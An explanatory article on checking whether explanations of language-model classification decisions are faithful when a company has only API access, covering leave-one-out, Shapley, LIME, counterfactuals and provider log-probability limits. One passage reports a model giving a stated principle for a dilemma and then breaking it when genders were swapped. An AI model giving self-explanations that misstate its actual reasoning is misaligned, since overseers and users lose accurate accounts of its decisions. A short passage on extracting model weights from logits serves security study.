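# Validating explanations of language model decisions when only API access is available

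## What does it mean to explain a model's decision and to validate the explanation?

An explanation of a language model's decision describes what led the model to its answer, such as which words influenced it or what would have changed it. Validating the explanation means checking that it is true of the model. Companies that use language models to sort messages, screen applications or flag risks often have to explain the models' decisions, and a false explanation can look sensible. Many of these companies do not run the model themselves but use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send text and receive an answer but not see the computation that produced it.

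### A language model as a classifier

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares this to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, extended from two possible outcomes to every token in the vocabulary.

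To make a classifier out of this, a company writes a fixed prompt containing instructions and a list of labels, inserts the text it wants to classify, and ends the prompt where the answer should begin. It then looks only at the tokens that stand for labels and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. The classification benchmark *BTZSC* (2026) gives each label a single character, such as A or B, and computes

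p(label k | text) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

where z_k is the model's logit (its raw score) for the character of label k, and K is the number of labels. The label with the highest probability wins.

As a typical example, suppose a bank uses a language model to sort incoming messages into complaints, questions and requests. A customer writes: "My card was charged twice and nobody has answered my emails." The model gives the next token a 0.69 probability of being "complaint", 0.045 of being "question" and 0.015 of being "request". The remaining 0.25 goes to tokens that don't stand for any label. Dividing the three label probabilities by their sum, 0.75, gives 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, so the message goes to the complaints team. The bank wants to show which words led the model to choose that label.

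The formula can be hard to apply in practice. Labels such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" start with the same token, so *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) computes their probabilities by going through each label one token at a time. Some models' token probabilities are also unavailable. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 30 models on discrete decisions, used the open models' probabilities at the answer token but had the closed general-purpose models write a number for each option in their replies. A few services, including OpenAI's Decisions API, returned option probabilities directly.

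*Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) points out that the order in which a prompt lists the labels can affect the result, so the figure of 0.92 and the explanation apply to the specific prompt and label order that produced the decision. The figure means a 92% chance that the message is a complaint only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 92% of the answers it gives with 92% confidence are right. Dhar and colleagues describe current models as typically overconfident. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with randomly chosen examples in the prompt, they measured an average calibration error of 12.2%, which their correction reduced to 4.5%.

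An explainer tracks how a number, the decision score, changes when the input changes, so calibration matters less for explaining a decision than one might expect. The decision score is often the probability itself. It is also often the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because probabilities near one barely change even when the odds change a lot. For example, when the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1.

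### Four kinds of explanation

An *attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the decision. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes a word, queries the model again, and records how much the decision score falls. If the bank deletes "twice" and the probability of "complaint" goes from 0.92 to 0.90, "twice" scores 0.02. Other methods would give different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each depends on how a word's absence is defined and what the input is compared with. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

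A *local surrogate* is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME. To explain the classification of a text, LIME creates many variants with random words removed, records the classifier's output for each, gives more weight to variants close to the original, and fits a linear model that uses only a few words. The linear model's weights for those words are the explanation. They describe the classifier's behaviour around that text and may be quite wrong for another.

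A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have produced a different decision. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that the bank would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. The statement describes how the decision depends on outside facts without describing the algorithm's internal logic, which is why Wachter and colleagues thought it suitable for people who will never see the algorithm. Usually many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the one with the smallest change is not always the most useful. For the bank customer's message, one counterfactual might be that the model would have called it a question if it had read only "My card was charged".

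A *self-explanation* is the model's own written account of why it gave an answer, such as "The customer reports a billing error and is frustrated by the lack of a reply." It is easy to obtain and reads well, but it is also generated text, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that it reflects the computation that produced the label.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Most later work takes its definition of a good explanation from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates two properties that researchers had been conflating. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) shows that an explanation can have one property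 without the other. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would not help anyone understand the decision. If the bank instead asked its own staff which words make the message a complaint, and presented their answer as the model's reasons, the explanation would be plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

A model's explanation can be reasonable even when its own behaviour contradicts it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. The model chose to stay on course, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it broke that principle and swerved into the men.

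Ribeiro's group found something like the reverse, an explanation that looked wrong but was very probably correct. Their classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the fault was very probably in the classifier rather than in LIME. Lyu and colleagues draw the general lesson that when an explanation looks wrong, either the model reasons differently from people or the explanation is unfaithful, and examining the explanation more closely will not show which.

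Explanations that help people do their jobs are useful, but their usefulness is not evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was random.

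*Stability* is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Suppose changing "was charged" to "got charged" in the customer's message leaves the label the same and barely changes its probability, but the top-scoring word jumps from "twice" to "emails". The explanation is then unstable. This test relies on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found throughout the literature, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly. They note that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. For example, a program that always highlights the longest word in a message would pick "answered" here and keep picking it through most small edits, but would reveal nothing about the model. Conversely, if the model itself reacts erratically to small edits, a faithful explanation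 should change with it.

### Two conditions that can be checked

It is hard to test whether an explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) replaces this criterion with two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores in an attribution to predict the effects of interventions on the input, within a stated tolerance. *Validity* requires those interventions to produce inputs the model can properly handle, in the strict sense that its training covered such inputs.

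The bank's message shows what agreement involves. Suppose the bank treats the two grievances as the parts to be scored and gets these answers:

| Message sent | Probability of "complaint" |
|---|---|
| My card was charged twice and nobody has answered my emails | 0.92 |
| My card was charged and nobody has answered my emails | 0.90 |
| My card was charged twice | 0.89 |
| My card was charged | 0.15 |

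Leave-one-out gives "twice" a score of 0.02 and the clause about the emails 0.03. Each score exactly matches the effect of deleting that part because the bank calculated it from that deletion, so the match doesn't test the explanation. A more informative test is a deletion that wasn't used to calculate the scores, such as removing both grievances together. Adding the scores predicts that this will lower the probability by 0.05, to 0.87, but it actually falls to 0.15. Either grievance is enough to make the message a complaint, so removing one changes almost nothing, and an explanation built from single deletions makes both seem unimportant. Adding the scores assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, which isn't true here.

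Validity concerns the edits. Deleting "charged" leaves "My card was twice and nobody has answered my emails", which is ungrammatical. If the probability drops, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence, and the bank cannot tell which. Madsen and colleagues conclude that explaining an ordinary model after training cannot *guarantee* either condition. They have an interest in that conclusion because they work at Guide Labs, which trains its own model to meet both, partly by masking tokens throughout training so that its training includes text with gaps. Still, their point about validity is hard to dispute. A customer with only API access does not know what the training covered. It can at most prefer edits that leave an ordinary sentence, such as replacing "twice" with "once", and accept that this falls short of the strict definition.

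### What the bank can see

How much anyone can check depends on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrow a scale from software security. With *black-box* access, a person can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds limited information from inside the system, such as some internal activations and the probabilities from which the model samples its tokens. *White-box* access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output responds to tiny internal changes), and the ability to train the model further. Separately, they describe *outside-the-box* access to information about the system's development, such as documentation and training data.

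A bank whose API returns only text therefore has black-box access. If the API also returns token probabilities, the bank has very limited grey-box access, which is close to black-box because it still sees no weights, activations or gradients. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box explanation methods often fail to identify causal relationships between input and output, and that an adversary can exploit them to make harmful decisions look innocent. They add that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out. Their argument was aimed at auditors, who might be able to insist on more access, whereas an API customer is in a weaker position to do so.

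### No record of the true reason

More access would not remove the central difficulty, though. The bank can check the model's *labels* by having experienced staff label a few hundred messages and counting the disagreements, but it has no comparable reference for the model's *reasons*. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot supply one, because anyone who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations would not need them. Human judgement about the correct label does not help either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong decision has to report whatever caused the error. Nor do the weights provide a record of the reasons, because a model can encode a fact about a text without using it in the decision. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, assessed through proxies that rest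 on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

The bank can test the predictions that follow from an explanation by sending more messages. An attribution implies something about what happens when certain words are removed. A surrogate yields a number for every variant of the message, and a counterfactual names an input and the decision it should produce. Even a self-explanation can be tested this way, because Mayne and colleagues propose that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar inputs.

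An explanation must pass such checks to be faithful, but passing them does not prove that it is. Lyu and colleagues still think it reasonable to grow more confident as an explanation survives more of them. They also point out that two sorting algorithms can return identical results for every list while working in entirely different ways. Matching behaviour therefore cannot show how a model reached its output, so queries alone can never establish faithfulness. From outside, the bank can support the claim that the decision depended on particular words, which is most of what it set out to show.

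Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will go wrong somewhere. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. For the bank, a useful finding might be that its scores predict the effect of removing a phrase to within 0.05 on nine out of ten billing messages, but do much worse on messages that contain two grievances.

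## Why can explainers that read a model's internals not be used through an API?

Many of the best-known methods for explaining a language model's decision use numbers the model computes while producing its answer. An API customer never receives those numbers, and some of the methods also require changing them while the model runs.

The server replaces each token of the bank customer's message with a vector, the token's *embedding*, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so the vector for "twice" can take in information from "charged". A small network then transforms each vector separately. The vectors these steps produce are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model computes its logits from the vector at the point where the answer should begin,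 and the bank receives "complaint". A *representation-based explainer* works on values the model computes between receiving the message and returning the answer.

### Five methods and where they stop

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gives each word a score. It does so with gradients of the decision score. The gradient at the message itself can mislead, because a model that is already almost certain barely reacts to small changes. The method therefore starts from a neutral baseline, such as a message whose embeddings are all zero, moves towards the real message in small steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

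IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the decision score, x the embeddings of the message, x′ the baseline, and i a single coordinate. A word's score is the sum of the values for its coordinates, and the scores of all the words add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.30 for the baseline and 0.92 for the message, the word scores add up to 0.62. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough.

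An API customer cannot take even the first of those steps. The point halfway between the baseline and "twice" is a vector that corresponds to no word, so the customer cannot send it to an API that accepts only text. The customer also cannot get the gradient, because computing it requires a backward pass through the model, which the server does not need to run to produce an answer.

Attention weights need no extra computation of that kind. For each position, an attention head (one of many in a layer) assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, and the weights add up to one. The API doesn't return these weights, but the bank may not be losing much, because a large weight on "twice" may not mean that "twice" mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction.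 Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping them afterwards is a poor test. Even if they are right, someone would still have to show that the weights explain a particular model's decisions. There are also many weights, since a model with 80 layers of 64 heads produces 5,120 sets for every position.

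A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the activations contain information about anger. It would record them for a thousand messages, have staff mark which writers are angry, and fit a logistic regression that predicts those marks from the activations. If the probe works on new messages, the activations contain the information, although the model may not use it to choose the label. The bank can't train this probe because it can't record the activations through the API. Some providers sell vectors, but these can come from a separate model. For example, Google offers gemini-embedding-2, which turns text and images into vectors, but a probe trained on those vectors would describe gemini-embedding-2 rather than the model that sorted the message.

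*Activation patching* can show whether the model uses a piece of information. A researcher runs the model on two messages that differ in one respect, such as "charged twice" and "charged once", and saves the activations from the first run. The researcher then runs the second message again, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If this raises the probability of "complaint" most of the way back to its level in the first run, information that affects the decision passed through that layer and position. Meng, Bau and colleagues used a version of this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model retrieves facts. The method requires reading activations and overwriting them during a run, and an API allows neither. The bank can replace "twice" with "once" in the message, but that changes everything downstream at the same time, so the bank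 learns whether the word mattered but not where in the model it took effect.

Single coordinates of an activation rarely mean anything to a person. A *sparse autoencoder* addresses this by rewriting the whole activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),  ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising the total size of f, so that most entries of f are zero for any given text. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and name the entry, for example "billing error". In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million entries in f on Claude 3 Sonnet, which they could do because their employer owns the model. A customer has no activations on which to train an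 autoencoder, and could not use one trained by somebody else because it needs the same model's activations as input.

API customers can therefore replace some of these methods better than others. Integrated gradients produces word scores, and a customer can get a different kind of word score by deleting words and querying the model again. Probes, patching experiments and autoencoders are used to study what happens inside the model, and queries offer no real substitute for them.

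### What the leading APIs return in late 2026

Log-probabilities are the one internal quantity that API customers could often get, but they are becoming harder to get as providers move to models that reason before answering.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires customers to remove temperature and top_p (which control how randomly the model picks its tokens) and the log-probability settings from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. OpenAI recommends Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, for focused, high-volume tasks, and sorting a bank's messages fits that description. The bank may therefore be able to keep its log-probabilities if it accepts a weaker model with reasoning switched off. It would also have to switch reasoning off in the live system, because log-probabilities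 obtained without reasoning don't explain decisions made with it.

The restriction predates GPT-6. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer says they lost log-probabilities when they moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and a reply traces the change to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's Decisions API, which returns a probability for each option, is a separate service.

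Customers have even less control over Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists no log-probability setting among the basic settings. Customers must omit temperature, top_p and top_k, and they get an error if they try to turn thinking off or use a prefill. A prefill is text that the customer writes as the opening of the model's answer, such as "The category is", so that the next token has to be the label. Prefilling was a convenient way to fix the exact point of decision. Another old method was to limit the output to a single token, but on Fable 5.2 a very low limit can result in no answer, because thinking counts towards it.

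The bank can still request structured output, which restricts the reply to a set format. Anthropic does not offer this feature to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, as a bank might well do, and tells them to check the format in their own code.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, told developers that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box." That was an overstatement, because log-probabilities measure how strongly the model preferred a label but don't explain why. Developers in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that log-probability requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had been working, then began to fail with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model." Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models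 (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer posting as J_Kvt got no log-probabilities from either model, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply says this is intended and applies to all 3.x models.

The error message is the best evidence here because it comes from Google's own service. However, the request reference, Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, lists a setting that returns log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens. It excludes no model from that setting, though it marks other settings as unsupported on Gemini 4. Google's migration checklist for Gemini 4 tells customers to remove temperature, top_p, top_k and prefilled turns, but doesn't mention log-probabilities. A company that needs log-probabilities should therefore send a test request to the exact model before building anything that uses them. Falling back on an older model may not be possible, because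 Google has limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users since September 2026.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Temperature and top_p | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Always on |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | With reasoning off | Optional |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | Absent from the basic settings | Customer must omit them | Always on |
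| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Missing, according to J_Kvt | No effect | Adjustable |
| Google: Gemini 4 | Absent from the checklist | Customer must remove them | "Low" or higher |

The entry "no effect" means that the model ignores the setting without returning an error. According to the July 2026 notes in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* feed, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite treat a custom temperature this way. A bank that sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers may never notice that the setting does nothing, because its requests still succeed. If an answer then changes after the bank deletes a word, the deletion may not be the cause.

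### What a log-probability reveals

Where a customer can get log-probabilities, they give an exact reading of one small part of the model's internal state. Let h be the vector that the last layer produces at the point where the answer begins, and w_k the model's output weights for the token of label k. In the usual design the logit of that label is z_k = w_k · h, and its log-probability is

log p_k = w_k · h − log Σ_v exp(w_v · h)

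The sum on the right runs over the whole vocabulary. It is the *normalising constant*, which makes the probabilities add up to one, and the customer cannot calculate it from a handful of returned tokens. It is the same for every label, however, so it disappears when the customer subtracts one log-probability from another:

log p_a − log p_b = (w_a − w_b) · h

The left side is the log-odds of label a against label b, which the customer can calculate from two returned numbers. The right side is the projection of h onto a single direction, w_a − w_b, multiplied by the length of w_a − w_b.

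Dong gives an example output for the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". Subtracting the other two from the first gives log-odds for "Neutral" of 4.80 against "Positive", or about 122 to 1, and 5.61 against "Negative", or about 273 to 1. In the bank's example, the log-odds of "complaint" against "question" are log(0.69 / 0.045), or 2.73. The rescaled probabilities, 0.92 and 0.06, give the same log-odds.

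This is useful for explanations built from queries. If deleting "twice" changes the final vector from h to h′, the log-odds fall by exactly (w_a − w_b) · (h − h′), so the bank is measuring a real movement inside the model, along the direction that separates the two labels. It cannot detect movement at right angles to that direction. With three labels it gets two independent numbers, whereas h in a large model has thousands of coordinates. A furious message and a polite one about the same double charge could have identical log-odds but very different vectors. The bank also doesn't know w_a − w_b, so it learns how far h extends along a direction it cannot identify.

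Some practical details complicate the formula. If a label falls outside the 20 tokens that the API returns, the bank knows only that the label's probability is no higher than the lowest one on the list. A label with several tokens has a new h at each token. If the service divides the logits by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, it also divides the log-odds by that temperature. A few models also compress their logits at the last step, so their log-odds are no longer an exact projection.

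Reasoning changes the meaning of the number altogether. If the model writes some reasoning r before it answers, then

p(label | message) = Σ_r p(r | message) × p(label | message, r)

A log-probability at the answer token would give only the last factor, and only for the reasoning the model wrote on that run. That reasoning has usually determined the answer by then, so the factor will be close to one even for a message that the model would label differently on another run. Restoring log-probabilities to reasoning models would therefore not restore the bank's old decision score.

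Providers also have a security reason to restrict access to these numbers. The full list of logits for any prompt is a fixed matrix of output weights multiplied by h, so lists from many prompts carry information about the matrix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to extract the whole output layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20 in queries. They also learned that the models' final vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 coordinates. Neither OpenAI nor Google cites this risk in its migration guide, so it may not be why the newer models no longer return log-probabilities.

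### Running the tools on the provider's servers

A customer can use a model's internal quantities without holding a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors could run white-box tools on a developer's servers through an interface that does not give them the weights. For example, the bank could send the message, a baseline and the label "complaint", and the server would run integrated gradients and return one number for each of the eleven words. For a patching experiment, the bank would send two messages and name a layer and a position, and the server would return the new label probabilities.

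The case for such access is that it allows stronger tests while the developer keeps control of its main asset. With gradients, an auditor can find failure-causing inputs much faster than by trial and error, and activations can reveal information that never appears in the output. Casper and colleagues would add physical safeguards, such as examining the model on the developer's premises, and legal ones, such as confidentiality agreements.

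Remote access to a model's internals is already possible for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), hosts large open-weight models. Researchers send it code that reads or changes activations, and the service runs the code inside the model and returns the results. Commercial providers also already run part of the necessary computation. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from November 2026. Fine-tuning requires computing gradients from a customer's examples, but Google doesn't return those gradients to the customer.

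Giving customers access to a closed model's internals could reveal its weights. If a server returned h along with a label's logit, a customer could collect as many independent pairs as h has coordinates and solve linear equations for w_k. A safe interface would have to return summaries, such as word scores, and limit how many a customer could request. Leaks would be harder to rule out if customers had more freedom to choose their own tools. The bank would also have to trust that the provider had run the method correctly and on the same version of the model that made the decision.

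None of the three providers lists access to model internals in the documentation discussed here. Google's response fields cover text, safety ratings, citations, token counts and log-probabilities, but not activations, attention weights or gradients. OpenAI describes no such access for GPT-6, and the basic settings Anthropic gives for Fable 5.2 don't include it. A provider could still grant a regulator or an auditor deeper access under a private contract, but an ordinary customer cannot count on that.

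Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), put more weight on what outsiders can learn from queries. They conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it protects trade secrets and personal data reasonably well and makes audits easier to standardise and cheaper to run. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test: the auditor starts with a specific claim about the system and looks for evidence against it. The claim determines how much further access the auditor needs.

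The bank can check the claim "Replacing 'twice' with 'once' would not have changed where we sent your message" with a few queries, because it is about the model's behaviour. Activations would add little. "The model judged you to be angry and gave your message priority for that reason" is a claim about an internal step. Queries could show that angrier wording raises priority, but not whether the model judged the writer's mood or simply reacted to certain words, so the bank should not send a customer that explanation.

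## How can a decision be explained by changing the input and asking again?

A bank that can only send messages to a model and read the answers can still experiment on it by changing the customer's message, sending the new version, and recording how the decision score changes. Query-only methods differ in which versions they need and how they turn the answers into an explanation, but they all start by dividing the message into n *units*, such as words or phrases. Let N be the full set of units and v(S) the decision score when the message keeps only the units in S. The examples below assume an API that returns a probability for each label.

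Suppose the bank takes two phrases as its units, "charged twice" and "nobody has answered", and deletes one or both while leaving the other words in place:

| Phrases kept | Probability of "complaint" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 |
| "charged twice" only | 0.90 |
| "nobody has answered" only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Either phrase is enough to make the message a complaint, as with the two grievances in the earlier example. These four probabilities are all we can learn from deleting the two phrases, yet the standard methods turn them into scores for "charged twice" ranging from 0.02 to 0.31.

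### Removing one unit at a time

Leave-one-out scores unit i by the drop that follows its removal:

LOO_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes n + 1 calls, one for the original message and one for each of the n units, so scoring the eleven words of the bank's message takes twelve calls. Each of the two phrases scores 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02.

That is the right number for a customer who asks whether the message would have gone elsewhere without the remark about the double charge. It is too small as a share of the credit, as in the earlier example. The two scores add up to 0.04, but removing both phrases causes a drop of 0.62. The scores are too large when the decision requires both phrases. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ as an example of interacting features. It equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1, and the scores add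 up to 2 when the total credit is only 1.

Small differences also need repeated measurements. If the probability varies by 0.02 between identical requests, the bank can't distinguish a leave-one-out score of 0.02 from that variation until it has sent each version several times and averaged the answers.

### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose the bank starts with neither phrase and puts them back one at a time. The first phrase raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60, and the second adds only 0.02. If the bank picks the order at random, each phrase comes first half the time, so its average gain is (0.60 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.31. In general,

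φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of units that do not include i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the units in S come before i in a random order.

Sarpong and Commey set out the four conditions that only this formula satisfies:

- The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total change from removing every unit.
- Two units that always have the same effect get the same score.
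- A unit that never has any effect gets zero.
- If the decision score is a weighted sum of two others, each unit's Shapley value is the same weighted sum of its values for those two.

The first condition holds here because 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. However, no single experiment gives 0.31. Removing "charged twice" lowers the probability by 0.02 if the other phrase is present and by 0.60 if it is not.

An exact calculation needs one call for every combination of units, or 2ⁿ calls for n units. Eleven words take 2,048 calls, and twenty take over a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation infeasible at roughly that size. Sampling random orders and averaging the gains takes fewer calls. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. With eleven words, each order passes through ten versions between the empty and the full message, which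 all orders share, so 100 orders take at most 1,002 calls.

*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), reaches the same values by regression. It describes each version by a list z of ones and zeros, with 1 for a unit that stays and 0 for one that goes, and fits φ₀ + Σ φ_i z_i to the model's answers. A version that keeps k units gets the weight

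π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty message, so the fit has to match both exactly. Among the rest, versions that are nearly full or nearly empty count most. With eleven words, a version missing one word has 126 times the weight of a version that keeps five.

This regression gives the exact Shapley values when fitted to all 2ⁿ versions and approximates them when fitted to a sample. In the bank example, it must predict 0.30 for a message with neither phrase and 0.92 for a message with both. The phrases are symmetric, so they split the 0.62 difference equally, at 0.31 each. The regression therefore predicts 0.61 for a message with one phrase, but the model's answer is 0.90.

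### Fitting a line near the message

LIME, the local surrogate that Ribeiro's group introduced, also fits a linear model to variants of the message, but its weights express closeness to the original. It chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − w₀ − Σ w_i z_i ]²,  with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

where f(z) is the model's decision score for the variant, D(z) is the variant's distance from the original, usually the cosine distance between word counts, and σ is the *kernel width*. A small σ makes LIME ignore all but the closest variants.

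If the bank gives all four versions equal weight, the best fit is 0.445 plus 0.31 for each phrase present. These coefficients equal the Shapley values here, but with three or more units the two usually differ, because the unweighted fit averages equally over all versions and the Shapley value averages over all orders in which the units can be added. The fit explains about 70% of the variance in the four probabilities. It misses each probability by 0.145 and predicts an impossible 1.065 for the full message. Using log-odds keeps predictions within the possible range but raises the share explained only to about 73%, because a sum of separate contributions cannot express that either phrase alone is enough.

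The scores depend heavily on the closeness weights. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75. If the bank uses that width in the formula above and sets the distance of the version with neither phrase to 1, each phrase scores 0.16. With a width of 0.25, the version with neither phrase has almost no weight, and each score falls to 0.02, the leave-one-out result. With a very large width, each score returns to 0.31.

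| Score for "charged twice" | How the bank gets it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Leave-one-out | Effect of the phrase when the other one is present |
| 0.60 | Adding it to the version with neither | Effect of the phrase when the other one is absent |
| 0.31 | Shapley value | Average of those two effects |
| 0.16 | LIME with a width of 0.75 | Slope of a line that fits best near the full message |

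Each of the four scores correctly measures something different, so none of them is the only measure of the phrase's importance. A reader who wants to know why the message went to the complaints team would learn more from the sentence "either phrase would have been enough", which no single score conveys.

Choosing the width involves a trade-off that Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, put into a formula. If δ is the size of the perturbations, the expected squared error of a local linear fit is roughly

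error(δ) = ‖H‖² δ⁴ / 36 + s² / (m δᵈ)

H measures how sharply the model's response curves, s² is the variance of the noise, m is the number of samples and d is the number of features. The first term grows with δ because a straight line fits a curved response worse over a wider area. The second term shrinks because larger changes are easier to distinguish from the noise. The best size is δ = [9 d s² / (m ‖H‖²)]^(1/(4+d)), so the bank should use smaller perturbations when the response is more curved or it can make more queries. Chen and colleagues derived this formula for perturbing numerical weights that a model attaches to its own stated reasons. Words are either present or absent, so the formula is only a guide to how many words to remove at once.

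In the same paper, Chen and colleagues ran LIME on GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, using film reviews, prompts that may only seem harmful, and hateful comments. The average share of variance explained ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so in every combination the linear model missed, on average, more than half of the variation. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, since the study relied on probabilities that the models stated in their answers. Still, a company that reports LIME weights should report the share of variance explained too, because a low value means the weights describe only a small part of the model's behaviour near the message.

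### Searching for the smallest edit that changes the label

A counterfactual search looks for the version x′ that is closest to the original message x and gets a different label. For deletions, the bank can try deleting every single unit, then every pair, then every triple, and stop when the label first changes. This ensures that any deletion it finds is the smallest that works. Trying all deletions of up to three words takes 11 + 55 + 165 = 231 calls for an eleven-word message and 166,750 for a hundred-word message.

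When each of the two phrases is treated as a unit, removing either one leaves the probability at 0.90, and removing both lowers it to 0.30. The bank has three labels, so the other two share the remaining 0.70, and one of them must have at least 0.35. Removing both phrases is therefore the smallest deletion that changes the label. This counterfactual shows that either phrase alone is enough to keep the label, a redundancy that the attribution scores do not show.

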